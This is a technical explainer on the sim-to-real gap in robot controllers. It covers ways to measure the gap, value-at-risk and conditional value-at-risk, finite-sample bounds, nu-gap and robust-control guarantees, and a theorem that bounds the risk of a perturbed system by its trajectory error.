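# The sim-to-real gap and the worst-case risk of a perturbed system relative to its nominal model

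## Simulation, reality and the measurement of risk

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a machine behaves in a computer simulation and how it behaves in the physical world. It matters most for controllers, the rules that turn a robot's sensor readings into commands such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Engineers design and test many controllers in simulation because simulated trials are fast and cheap, and a simulated crash damages no equipment. But every simulator leaves something out, so a controller that never failed in simulation can still fail on the real machine. Control theorists, statisticians and roboticists have tried to calculate how large the risk of failure can be on the real system, given the risk in the simulator.

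### A car in a corridor

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) describes an F1/10 car, a racing car at a tenth of full size, that had to drive around a square of hallways with right-angle turns. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, which uses laser rays to measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. In the version that drove the physical car, a small neural network took 21 of these distances and returned a steering angle ten times a second, while the throttle stayed fixed at a top speed of roughly 2.4 metres per second. The network learned entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward: ten points for every step without a crash, minus 100 for a crash, and a small penalty for hard steering on the straights. For several of the networks, a verification tool then proved that the simulated car would never come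 within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run.

The real hallway had the same dimensions but also had reflective surfaces. A ray that strikes polished metal can bounce away, and the sensor registers open space where there is a wall. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a later paper on the same car, describes the effect as gaps that appear in the surroundings. After the team covered most of the reflective surfaces, about 90% of runs were safe. With the surfaces uncovered, the car crashed more often, and one controller went from nine safe runs in ten to none.

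Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, took up the same car and wrote its simulated version as a pair of equations:

$$X(t+1)=f\big(X(t),\,u(Y(t)),\,V(t)\big),\qquad Y(t)=g\big(X(t),\,W(t)\big).$$

Here $X$ is the state (position, speed and heading), $Y$ the sensor readings, $u$ the controller, $f$ the law of motion and $g$ the model of the sensor; $V$ and $W$ are random disturbances. These equations describe the nominal system, the model engineers use to design and test the controller. A perturbed system runs the same controller but differs in some other way. It may be the same equations with different disturbances, a more detailed simulator, or the physical car. In the corridor, the problem is almost entirely in $g$. The motion model is decent at low speed, but the LiDAR model leaves out reflections.

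"Reality gap" is the older name for the problem. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, used it in evolutionary robotics, where an algorithm breeds controllers over many generations and so needs far more trials than a physical robot can perform. They bred controllers in simulation for a two-wheeled robot under six centimetres across, then loaded them onto the robot. The match between simulated and real behaviour depended on the noise in the simulation, and was very good when the noise level was realistic. Jakobi and colleagues also quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought programs that work on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Rusu, Večerík and Rothörl (2016), in *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*, use both "sim-to-real" and "reality gap", and the 2019 car paper uses "sim2real gap".

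The term "reality gap" has no settled definition. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) uses it for a difference in performance. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and calls the difference in results the performance gap. Some doubt that the subject is new. *Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* (Höfer, Bekris and colleagues, 2020) records a staged debate in which one side traced the methods to control theory of the 1960s to 1980s. The other side replied that no simulator will ever be exact, so extracting useful information from an inexact one is a field of its own.

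### Five quantities under one name

At least five different quantities go by the name of the gap.

- One-step state error. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, start both systems in the same state, give both the same command, and measure how far apart they are one model step later. Their gap is a single number at least as large as that distance for every state and command. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, use a bound that varies with the state and the command, a simulation-gap function.
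- Trajectory error. This is the largest distance over time between paired runs, $\sup_t\|\overline X(t)-X(t)\|$, where the bar marks the perturbed system. Paired runs share a starting state and, where possible, the same random disturbances.
- Difference in average reward. The performance gap of Aljalbout and colleagues is $|J_{\text{sim}}-J_{\text{real}}|$, where $J$ is the expected sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less.
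- Distance between distributions. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, compare the whole spread of costs over many runs. They take the largest amount by which the simulated share of runs at or below some cost exceeds the real share.
- Difference in risk. Cleaveland and colleagues summarise each system's runs by one number for risk and subtract the nominal number from the perturbed one. They call the possible increase the risk verification gap.

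One of these quantities can change while another stays the same, as the car shows. For a given state and steering command, the metal on the wall does not affect where the car goes in the next tenth of a second, so the one-step state error is the same whether the metal is bare or covered. For errors in the dynamics, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends sending identical commands to the simulator and the hardware and comparing the responses. The car would pass this replay test, because the fault arises only when the controller picks its next command from a false reading. The car then turns a little towards an opening that is not there, gets a new scan from a worse position, and steers again. According to *Physical AI*, a closed loop, in which each action shapes the next observation, amplifies a gap of any kind.

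A measured one-step gap may leave out important effects, such as noise. Sangeerth and colleagues tested a controller that allowed for a one-step gap at every state and command. They ran it 1,000 times from one starting point in Gazebo, a detailed robot simulator, and the robot collided in 44 runs. The earlier gap function had treated the simulator as deterministic, but Gazebo's sensors and motors are noisy.

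A small trajectory error can also greatly increase risk if risk is measured by the failure rate rather than by the safety margin. Suppose the simulated car clears its 0.3-metre limit by one centimetre in every run, and the real car drives two centimetres closer to the wall. The failure rate jumps from 0 to 100%, although the margin has shrunk by only two centimetres. The central theorem of Cleaveland and colleagues, which uses trajectory error to bound the increase in risk, applies to risk measured by margins.

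A large trajectory error can just as easily leave the risk unchanged. If the real car runs slightly slower than the simulated one, it may be a metre behind after five seconds, with both still safely in the middle of the hallway. In one comparison of two faulty-LiDAR models by Cleaveland and colleagues, the states of paired runs differed by as much as 2.57, while the risk differed by about 0.01. Average reward is also a poor guide to risk, because a fault that wrecks one run in fifty barely changes the average.

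The gap depends on the controller as well as the simulator. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, report on a four-legged robot whose best gait in simulation lost its advantage on the hardware, with a performance difference of more than 100%. The difference was under 10% for gaits that their algorithm had also selected for transferring well. Any figure for the gap therefore needs to be reported with the controller tested and the quantity measured.

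### A number for each run

Measuring risk first requires a score for a single run. Cleaveland and colleagues use a robustness value $\rho$, the smallest signed distance over the run. The signed distance at each moment is the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe state or, if the current state is already unsafe, the negative of the distance to the nearest safe state. This value distinguishes a car that narrowly avoided crashing from one that stayed in the middle of the hallway, whereas recording only whether the car crashed would score them the same.

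For the car, the unsafe states are those within 0.3 metres of a wall. A run whose closest approach is 0.22 metres has $\rho=-0.08$. A run whose closest approach is 0.45 metres has $\rho=0.15$, so any other run that stays less than 0.15 metres from it at every moment is also safe. This property later makes it possible to turn a bound on trajectory error into a bound on risk.

Many tasks involve more than keeping away from something. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for timed requirements, and its formulas combine conditions on the state with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In an example from the same paper, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline must return to the right range of distances from the pipe within a set number of seconds whenever it leaves that range. Each formula also gives each run a robustness value, and the version that is practical to compute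 is never larger than the true margin.

Risk measures usually apply to costs, where higher is worse, so the convention is to flip the sign and work with $Z=-\rho$. A negative cost then indicates safety.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The cost $Z$ varies from run to run, because the starting position and the sensor noise vary. A risk measure $R$ turns its whole distribution into one number, and $R(-\rho)$ is the robustness risk. The average is one such measure. Two others look at the bad end of the distribution. For a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, value-at-risk is

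$$\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(Z)=\inf\{z : P(Z\le z)\ge\tau\},$$

the smallest cost that a share $\tau$ of runs does not exceed. Conditional value-at-risk is the average over the remaining share,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z)=\frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \mathrm{VaR}_\gamma(Z)\,d\gamma .$$

Take twenty invented runs of the car, with these robustness values in centimetres, from best to worst:

24, 23, 22, 21, 21, 20, 19, 18, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 10, 8, 5, 2, −6.

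One of the twenty runs broke the limit. The average cost is −14.6, which looks safe. At $\tau=0.9$, the value-at-risk is the eighteenth-lowest cost, because eighteen of the twenty runs must lie at or below it. That cost is −5, still on the safe side. The conditional value-at-risk is the average of the two worst costs, −2 and 6, which is 2, on the unsafe side. If the worst run instead hit the wall, with a robustness value of −30 and so a cost of 30, the value-at-risk would stay at −5, because it does not depend on how bad the worst tenth of the runs are. The conditional value-at-risk would rise from 2 to 14.

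The choice between the two measures depends on the application. Value-at-risk suits checking, for example, whether a car keeps its distance in at least 90% of runs, since $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.9}(Z)\le 0$ holds exactly when the probability of keeping it is at least 0.9. Conditional value-at-risk suits cases where a hard crash is much worse than a light one.

Theorems about the gap depend on three properties that a risk measure may or may not have:

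- Monotone: if $Z\le Z'$ in every outcome, then $R(Z)\le R(Z')$. A system that never does worse has no higher risk.
- Translation-invariant: $R(Z+c)=R(Z)+c$ for any constant $c$. If every run loses two centimetres of margin, the risk rises by two centimetres.
- Subadditive: $R(Z+Z')\le R(Z)+R(Z')$. The risk of two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

The average and conditional value-at-risk have all three properties. Value-at-risk is monotone and translation-invariant but not subadditive. Suppose two independent faults each reduce the car's margin by ten centimetres in 6% of runs and have no effect otherwise. At $\tau=0.9$, each fault alone has a value-at-risk of zero. But at least one occurs in 11.6% of runs, so together they have a value-at-risk of ten centimetres. Adding two values-at-risk therefore does not always give an upper bound on the total value-at-risk.

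### Two meanings of "worst case"

People who work on risk use "worst case" for two different things. One is the bad tail of outcomes on a single system: the car, the corridor and the noise stay as they are, and some runs turn out badly. Conditional value-at-risk measures that. The other is the worst system in a set. The engineer does not know exactly which corridor the car will meet, so there is a collection $\mathcal S$ of systems that count as possible, and the question is how high the risk can be on any of them:

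$$R_{\text{worst}}=\sup_{S\in\mathcal S} R\big(-\rho(X_S)\big).$$

This is the worst-case risk. The supremum runs over systems. The tail is inside $R$, and $R$ could even be a plain average.

LiDAR faults illustrate the distinction. In one of their perturbed models, Cleaveland and colleagues choose five of the 21 rays at random at the start of each run and drop them for the whole run. This model is a single system with a wide spread of outcomes. There are 20,349 ways to choose five rays from 21, and a few especially harmful choices would have almost no effect on the value-at-risk at 0.9 because they are rarely drawn. A real door frame, however, may knock out the same five rays on every lap. To guard against that, one would treat each choice as a separate system and find the largest of the 20,349 risks.

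An analysis can easily start with risk as the worst case over a set and end with risk under a probability distribution. Akella and colleagues use their one-step gap to define a set of allowed disturbances, then draw disturbances uniformly from that set to test a controller. The resulting guarantee applies to runs with uniformly random disturbances, and a disturbance that pushed the robot the same way at every step could do more harm than any run in the sample. Some risk measures connect the two meanings mathematically. Entropic value-at-risk, which Vincent and colleagues mention, equals the highest average loss over all distributions within a certain distance of the original one, a collection statisticians call an ambiguity set.

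### What a finite number of runs can establish

The formulas above assume that the distribution of $Z$ is known. In practice we have only $N$ simulated runs, and the twenty values in the example might have been favorable by chance. Vincent and colleagues collect bounds that account for this and need no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each bound holds with confidence $1-\delta$, meaning that if we repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh runs, the bound would be false in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the repetitions.

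For value-at-risk, the bound is one of the observed costs, which are sorted from lowest to highest as $Z_{(1)}\le\dots\le Z_{(N)}$. The $k$-th lowest falls below the true $\mathrm{VaR}_\tau$ only if at least $k$ runs landed below it. Each run does so with probability at most $\tau$, so a binomial tail bounds the chance of $k$ or more such runs. The bound is $Z_{(k)}$ for the smallest $k$ that makes this tail no larger than $\delta$. With 100 runs, $\tau=0.9$ and 95% confidence, this gives $k=96$, six places above the naive estimate, which is the 90th-lowest cost.

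With few runs, even the highest observed cost may not be high enough. It fails as a bound when all $N$ runs land below the true value-at-risk, which has probability at most $\tau^N$. So a bound exists only if $\tau^N\le\delta$, or

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\tau}.$$

At 95% confidence, this requires 29 runs for $\tau=0.90$, 59 for $\tau=0.95$ and 299 for $\tau=0.99$. By the same formula, 59 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the controller succeeds at least 95% of the time. The twenty runs in the example are too few for any statement at $\tau=0.9$ with that confidence, since $0.9^{20}$ is about 0.12.

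When some runs fail, the corresponding upper bound on the failure probability is the largest $q$ for which the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer is at least $\delta$. One failure in twenty runs gives a bound of 21.6%, more than four times the observed rate of 5%.

The choice of bound matters when samples are small. Cleaveland and colleagues bound the value-at-risk using a general inequality about whole distributions. At $\tau=0.9$ and 95% confidence, their formula needs about 890 runs to give any bound, while the sorted-cost method needs 29. The larger requirement mattered little in their case because they had 50,000 runs per controller.

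Conditional value-at-risk is harder, because it depends on the size of the very worst outcomes. Imagine a cost so rare that $N$ runs will probably miss it and so large that it dominates the average of the tail. No sample can rule that out, so any bound needs outside knowledge of the tail. The usual form of that knowledge is a ceiling $b$ that the cost never exceeds. The car has a natural one: its distance to a wall cannot go below zero, so the cost cannot exceed 30 centimetres. With $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$ and $k$ the smallest index for which $k/N\ge\tau+\varepsilon$, the bound for $\delta\le 0.5$ is

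$$\overline{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\tau=\frac{1}{1-\tau}\left[\varepsilon\, b+\Big(\frac{k}{N}-\varepsilon-\tau\Big)Z_{(k)}+\frac1N\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}Z_{(i)}\right].$$

In effect one takes a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability away from the best runs, places it at the ceiling, and then averages the worst $1-\tau$ as before. Setting $\tau=0$ gives a bound on the plain average. (Cleaveland and colleagues print a bound from the same source, but with $\tau$ standing for the size of the tail, which clashes with their own definition. The version here fits the definitions above.)

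The ceiling carries a lot of weight. At $\tau=0.9$ and 95% confidence it makes up 39% of the weighted average with 1,000 runs and still 5.5% with 50,000. Below a certain number of runs the formula gives nothing better than the ceiling itself:

| Level $\tau$ | Fewest runs for a VaR bound | Fewest runs for a CVaR bound below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 14,979 |

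These counts are for 95% confidence, and at the counts in the last column the bound is only a hair under the ceiling.

Choosing among controllers weakens the guarantee further. If an engineer tests six and keeps the one with the lowest bound, that bound is more likely than the others to have come from a lucky sample. Vincent and colleagues point out that Cleaveland and colleagues compare controllers without correcting for this. Computing each of the $m$ bounds with the smaller error rate $1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$ corrects for it. For six controllers and an overall error rate of 5%, each bound's error rate is 0.85%, and a value-at-risk bound at $\tau=0.9$ needs at least 46 runs per controller instead of 29.

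All of these bounds assume that the runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the simulator reproduces exactly the randomness the robot will meet. Vincent and colleagues say that neither assumption holds exactly in practice, and they give bounds adjusted for a stated amount of distribution shift, a difference between the simulated and real distributions of outcomes. Without an adjustment, the guarantee covers only the nominal system. For example, all six controllers that Cleaveland and colleagues tested appeared safe in simulation with an ideal LiDAR, but more runs would not have shown how the controllers handle reflected rays, because that simulator does not produce them.

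## Guarantees that hold for every system in a set

Control theory has an old method for this problem that requires no runs. The engineer assumes only that the real system belongs to a set of systems around the nominal model, then proves that the controller works on every system in the set. If the assumption holds, the proof covers the real system, even though nobody has written down its exact equations.

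### The small-gain condition

The classical theory deals with linear systems, which answer a sine wave with another sine wave of the same frequency. A transfer function $P(j\omega)$ gives, for each frequency $\omega$, how much the system amplifies the wave and how far it shifts it in time. Engineers call the system under control the plant. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, start from a common situation: the nominal plant $P_0$ is accurate at low frequencies and gets worse at high ones, where it leaves out such things as delays and the dynamics of motors and sensors. A weight $W$ states how large the relative error may be at each frequency. The uncertainty set is then

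$$P=P_0(1+W\Delta),\qquad \|\Delta\|_\infty\le 1,$$

where $\Delta$ is any stable system that amplifies no frequency by more than a factor of one.

Suppose a simulator leaves out a 50-millisecond delay in the steering motor. The relative error at frequency $\omega$ is $2|\sin(0.025\,\omega)|$, or 5% at 1 radian per second, 49% at 10 and 200% at 63. $W$ must be at least that large at each frequency for the set to contain the real motor.

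To test a controller $K$ against the whole set, one follows a signal that leaves $\Delta$, travels around the loop of controller and nominal plant, and arrives back at $\Delta$. Let $M$ be the transfer function of that trip. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames introduced in the 1960s, says that the loop is stable for every allowed $\Delta$ if and only if

$$\|M\|_\infty<1 .$$

If every signal shrinks on its way around the loop for every $\Delta$ in the set, then no signal can sustain itself. A self-sustaining signal $x$ would have to satisfy $x=M\Delta x$, but the size of $M\Delta x$ is at most $\|M\|_\infty\|\Delta\|_\infty\|x\|$, which is less than $\|x\|$. To prove the converse, Dahleh and colleagues take a frequency at which the gain of $M$ reaches one and construct a $\Delta$ in the set that returns the signal unchanged.

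For the set above, the condition becomes $|T(j\omega)|<1/|W(j\omega)|$ at every frequency, where $T=P_0K/(1+P_0K)$ is the response of the nominal closed loop to a command. With the missing delay, the loop may move up to twice as far as commanded at 10 radians per second, but must move less than half as far as commanded at 63. The controller has to keep the response to fast commands small because the model predicts fast movements poorly.

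The theorem is exact for this set, but the set is usually too big. Because the set limits only the size of the error, it contains the 50-millisecond delay and every other system with an error of that size, however complicated. Dahleh and colleagues give two cases where this matters: when two separate components are each uncertain, and when the engineer knows that the error shifts a wave by at most 30 degrees. In both cases, the small-gain test can reject a controller that would keep every physically possible plant stable.

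### The nu-gap metric

The small-gain test gives only a yes-or-no result. Bounding how much worse the real system can be requires a distance between plants, and the obvious distances are misleading. MathWorks' *gapmetric*, the manual page for a Matlab function, compares the unstable plant $1/(s-0.001)$ with the stable plant $1/(s+0.001)$. Without control, an offset of 1 grows to about 37 in an hour in the first plant and shrinks to 0.03 in the second. Yet under the feedback controller $C=1$, the two behave almost identically. The same page compares $50/(s+50)$ with a copy that has an extra lag of an eighth of a second. Both settle at the same value after a step input, but a fast controller designed for the first may fail on the second.

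Glenn Vinnicombe's nu-gap metric, from 1993, measures the distance as feedback experiences it. For plants with one input and one output it is

$$\delta_\nu(P_1,P_2)=\sup_\omega\frac{|P_1-P_2|}{\sqrt{(1+|P_1|^2)(1+|P_2|^2)}},$$

provided the two frequency responses pass a test that counts encirclements of a critical point; if they fail it, the distance is 1. The value always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.002 for the first pair of plants and 0.61 for the second.

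The distance goes with a stability margin $b(P,C)$, also between 0 and 1. Its inverse $1/b$ is the largest factor by which the closed loop amplifies disturbances at the plant's input and output, and $b=0$ if the loop is unstable. If the controller stays the same and the plant changes from $P_1$ to $P_2$, then

$$\arcsin b(P_2,C)\;\ge\;\arcsin b(P_1,C)-\arcsin\delta_\nu(P_1,P_2).$$

*Mu Analysis and Synthesis Toolbox* (2005), an older Matlab manual, credits the result to Qiu and Davison and to Vinnicombe. The arcsines come from geometry. At each frequency, one can plot $P_1$, $P_2$ and $-1/C$ as points on a sphere of diameter one. The formula for $\delta_\nu$ gives the largest straight-line distance between the two plants over all frequencies, and $b$ is the smallest such distance between the plant and $-1/C$. Taking the arcsine turns each distance into an angle, and angles on a sphere obey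 the triangle inequality.

If a controller has a margin of 0.4 in the simulator and the real plant is at a gap of 0.15, the arcsines of these numbers are 0.412 and 0.151. Their difference is 0.261, whose sine is 0.258, so the margin on the real plant is at least about 0.26. The worst amplification of disturbances rises from 2.5 to at most 3.9. *Stereographic Projection of Probabilistic Frequency-Domain Uncertainty* (2024) restates a simpler version that subtracts the gap directly from the margin and gives 0.25. If the gap were 0.4 or more, the bound would not guarantee any margin.

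This early bound on a perturbed system takes the nominal system's value and subtracts a penalty that depends only on how far apart the two systems are. Later work on risk uses the same form. As a rule for all controllers at once, the bound can't be improved much. In *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026) recall Vinnicombe's result that the gap is at most $\beta$ if and only if every controller with a margin above $\beta$ on the first plant stabilises the second. For a particular controller, the bound can be quite loose. In an example from MathWorks, the guaranteed margin is 0.058 and the actual margin is 0.099.

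*Distance Measures for Uncertain Linear Systems* (Lanzon and Papageorgiou, 2009) reports that engineers used this line of work to design controllers for a Harrier aircraft and tested them successfully in flight. The paper also gives an example with a lightly damped plant, one that keeps oscillating after a disturbance, where a distance tailored to the type of error does better than the nu-gap. *Extension of the ν-metric* (Ball and Sasane, 2010) extends the nu-gap metric to plants whose transfer functions are not ratios of polynomials. But all of these results concern linear systems, and $b$ measures stability rather than quantities such as how close a car comes to a wall.

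### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model with states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. In a robust Markov decision process those probabilities are themselves uncertain. The engineer specifies a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of allowed distributions, and at each step an adversary picks the one that hurts most. The best guaranteed value of a state satisfies

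$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. One starts with a guess for $V$, applies the right-hand side to every state, and repeats until the values stop changing. For a controller that already exists, the maximum over actions drops out.

The recursion works because the adversary chooses separately in every state, but this makes it more cautious than many real uncertainties warrant. For example, suppose a car's steering pulls to one side, in an unknown direction, and the car drives through a corridor with five left bends and five right bends. It crashes with probability 0.1 at each bend that turns opposite to the pull, and never at the others. A real car meets five dangerous bends whichever way it pulls, so it finishes with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. In the recursion,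 the adversary makes the steering pull opposite to the turn at every bend, so $V$ falls by a tenth at all ten and the guaranteed probability is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%.

The 35% is still a valid lower bound, since the adversary's choices include everything a real car could do, but it is computed for a car that doesn't exist. Here one could analyse the two cars separately, although that soon becomes impractical with many continuous parameters. If the uncertain quantity can differ from bend to bend, as the grip of the floor can, letting the adversary choose independently at each bend does not loosen the bound.

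Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, apply a recursion of this kind to the transfer from simulation to hardware. States and actions are continuous, and the adversary picks a bounded disturbance instead of a probability. For the systems they consider, the worst disturbance has a closed form. If it acts on the state and has size at most $\alpha$, it is

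$$\xi=-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla V}{\|\nabla V\|},$$

a push of full strength in the direction in which the value falls fastest. They use four adversaries, one each for the state, the action, the observation and the physical parameters. A single adversary with a large enough set would cover all four, but they expect the resulting controller to be too conservative, which is the problem of the ten bends again. On a physical pendulum and cartpole with added weights, their controllers were more robust than ones trained without an adversary.

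### Reachability with perception errors

Reachability analysis identifies the starting states from which some allowed disturbance can cause failure. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) extends it to controllers that rely on a camera or another imperfect sensor. Its method, RoVer-CoRe, treats the perception error $e$ as chosen by an adversary. The controller $\pi$ receives $x+e$ instead of the true state $x$, and $e$ can take any value within fixed bounds at any moment.

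Let $l(x)$ be the signed distance to the unsafe states. The method computes

$$V(x_0)=\min_{e(\cdot),\,d(\cdot)}\ \min_{t}\ l\big(x(t)\big),$$

where $d$ stands for other disturbances, such as wind. The inner minimum is the robustness value of a run, so $V(x_0)$ is the lowest robustness value that any allowed sequence of errors can produce from that start. If it is positive, every run is safe. In the language of risk, no run can cost more than $-V(x_0)$, so the average, the value-at-risk and the conditional value-at-risk all stay below that number as well, for every system in the set.

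The computation works backwards in time on a grid of states. At each grid point, it searches for the errors that push the system hardest towards lower $V$. This search is exact for a simple controller. For a neural network, a separate tool first computes the range of commands the network could output for any perception error within the bounds. The method then assumes the worst command in that range, which makes the result more conservative but preserves the guarantee.

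One case study is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator, then set bounds wide enough to contain a chosen share of them. If the aircraft starts on the centreline, it provably stays within 10 metres of it for 20 seconds, as long as the bounds contain no more than 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, the original controller fails the test, although others with different gains pass.

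The 99.68% figure is a share of images, and each run uses many. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, about 47% of runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds. The proof does not cover such a run, though it may still end safely. The images also came from a simulator, so a real camera on a wet runway may produce errors absent from the test set.

The second case study compares the worst-case calculation with random testing. A lunar rover drives between obstacles with its lights off, and its position estimate drifts. The team ran 10,000 simulations from each starting state on the grid, with errors drawn uniformly from the allowed range. The simulations missed many of the states that RoVer-CoRe identified as unsafe. Their results had already settled after 1,000 runs, so a few thousand more would hardly have helped. For each state it identifies as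 unsafe, RoVer-CoRe can also produce the exact sequence of errors that causes the crash.

How conservative a guarantee is also depends on the algorithm that computes it. An older kind of tool encloses the reachable states in a box or similar shape at each step, and the extra space inside these shapes accumulates. On a simplified rover problem, one such tool, NNV 2.0, computed an unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one from RoVer-CoRe, and the ratio grew over time. However, RoVer-CoRe uses a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per dimension, the rover's three state variables need a million points, and six would need a trillion.

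The car in the corridor would be a hard case for any of these methods. Its network takes raw LiDAR distances, so the natural set would let some rays wrongly register open space. If all 21 rays can fail at once, the adversary can hide every wall from the car, and no controller passes. If at most five can fail, the adversary can still choose a different five at every step, even though the metal that causes these readings in a real corridor stays in place.

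### Certainty inside the set

A proof that covers every system in a set includes rare combinations of perturbations that testing would miss, and it requires no assumption about how often they occur. Because the guarantee doesn't depend on frequency, a controller that fails on one system in a million is ruled out just like one that fails on half of them.

The larger weakness is that these guarantees depend on an assumed set. Guerrero and colleagues point out that computing the nu-gap requires the true plant, which the engineer doesn't have. Engineers usually assume instead that the plant lies within some distance of the model, but that distance may be too cautious or wrong. Guerrero and colleagues propose estimating the gap from experiments on the plant, and have tried this on simulated gas turbines. In *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*, Crespo, Kenny and Giesy make the same point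 about parameters such as masses and stiffnesses. They note that the guarantee is only as trustworthy as the chosen range, which is usually set by experts and may be fairly arbitrary.

Their remedy is to enlarge a ball or box around the nominal parameters until it touches the first value at which the controller breaks a requirement, rather than fix a set in advance and check it. The distance to that value is the safety margin. An engineer can then judge whether the real machine could plausibly be that far from the nominal model, which is often easier than choosing the set in advance. However, the search is a numerical optimisation and may stop at a failure that isn't the nearest one, which makes the computed margin too large.

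### A distribution over the parameters

Probabilistic robustness replaces the set with a distribution. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) covers both set-bounded uncertainty, where only the possible parameter values are known and the guarantee is worst-case, and stochastic uncertainty, where the parameters follow a distribution and the guarantee holds with high probability. For stochastic uncertainty, Badings samples parameter values, verifies the model for each one, and infers how the controller does on the rest. The arithmetic is the same as for simulated runs, so 59 independent draws without a failure again show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the distribution would pass.

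Renganathan (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric*, does this for the gap metric, a close relative of the nu-gap that obeys the same arcsine bound. The uncertain parameters $\theta$ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the gap between the nominal and the perturbed model becomes a random number. If the gap changes by at most $L$ times the change in the parameters, a standard inequality limits how far it strays above its mean:

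$$P\big(\mathrm{Gap}(\theta)\ge \mathbb E[\mathrm{Gap}]+\varepsilon\big)\le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2L^2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

For the earlier controller with a margin of 0.4, if the gap averages 0.15 and $L\sigma=0.05$, the probability that the gap exceeds 0.3 is at most 1.1%, so the real margin is at least 0.11 with probability of about 99%. The probability that the gap reaches 0.4, at which stability is no longer guaranteed, is below four in a million. A worst-case analysis over all values of a normal distribution could give no guarantee, because those values are unbounded.

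The reply is good when the distribution describes real variation, such as differences in motor strength across a production line. For a single robot, the distribution mostly expresses the engineer's uncertainty. The robot has one motor, and if that motor belongs to the failing 5%, the controller may fail on every run. Small probabilities are also very sensitive to the assumed spread. Doubling $L\sigma$ from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the bound from four in a million to 4.4%. Renganathan uses the normal distribution to simplify the exposition and mentions a weaker alternative that assumes only a mean and a covariance.

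A distribution over a model's parameters also covers only the systems that the model can represent. The model doesn't include the reflections in the hallway, so they have probability zero however wide the distribution is over the car's mass, tyre grip and LiDAR noise.

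## Bounding risk by the distance between trajectories

A reflection in the hallway can cause a crash only by moving the car off the path it would otherwise have taken. An engineer who knows that the real car always stays within five centimetres of its simulated path can therefore bound the risk of a crash without modelling the reflection. Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) use this idea to bound the risk verification gap, $R(-\rho(\overline X))-R(-\rho(X))$, by the trajectory error between paired runs of the perturbed and the nominal system. Their theory allows nonlinear systems and neural network controllers, but the engineer has to supply the trajectory error, which is the hardest part.

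### From trajectory error to risk

Suppose that paired runs never differ by more than $\Delta$ at any moment, so that $\sup_t\|\overline X(t)-X(t)\|\le\Delta$ in every outcome. Then every monotone and translation-invariant risk measure satisfies

$$R\big(-\rho(\overline X)\big)\le R\big(-\rho(X)\big)+\Delta .$$

The proof starts from the signed distance to the unsafe states, $s(x)$, which differs between two positions by at most the distance between them. If positions $x$ and $y$ are both safe, one can reach an unsafe state from $x$ by going to $y$ and then to the unsafe state nearest to $y$, so $s(x)\le\|x-y\|+s(y)$. The same holds with $x$ and $y$ exchanged, and a similar argument covers two unsafe positions. If $x$ is safe and $y$ is not, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point $b$. Then $s(x)\le\|x-b\|$ and $-s(y)\le\|b-y\|$, and adding these inequalities gives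 $s(x)-s(y)\le\|x-y\|$.

The robustness value of a run is its smallest signed distance. Let $t^*$ be the moment when the perturbed run reaches its own smallest value. Then

$$\rho(\overline X)=s(\overline X(t^*))\;\ge\; s(X(t^*))-\Delta\;\ge\;\rho(X)-\Delta .$$

The last step holds because the nominal run's signed distance is at least $\rho(X)$ at every time, including $t^*$, even if it is smallest at some other time.

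Negating both sides of the bound for single runs gives $-\rho(\overline X)\le-\rho(X)+\Delta$ in every outcome. Since $R$ is monotone, $R(-\rho(\overline X))\le R(-\rho(X)+\Delta)$, and by translation invariance the right side equals $R(-\rho(X))+\Delta$. Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk both have these two properties, so the theorem covers them.

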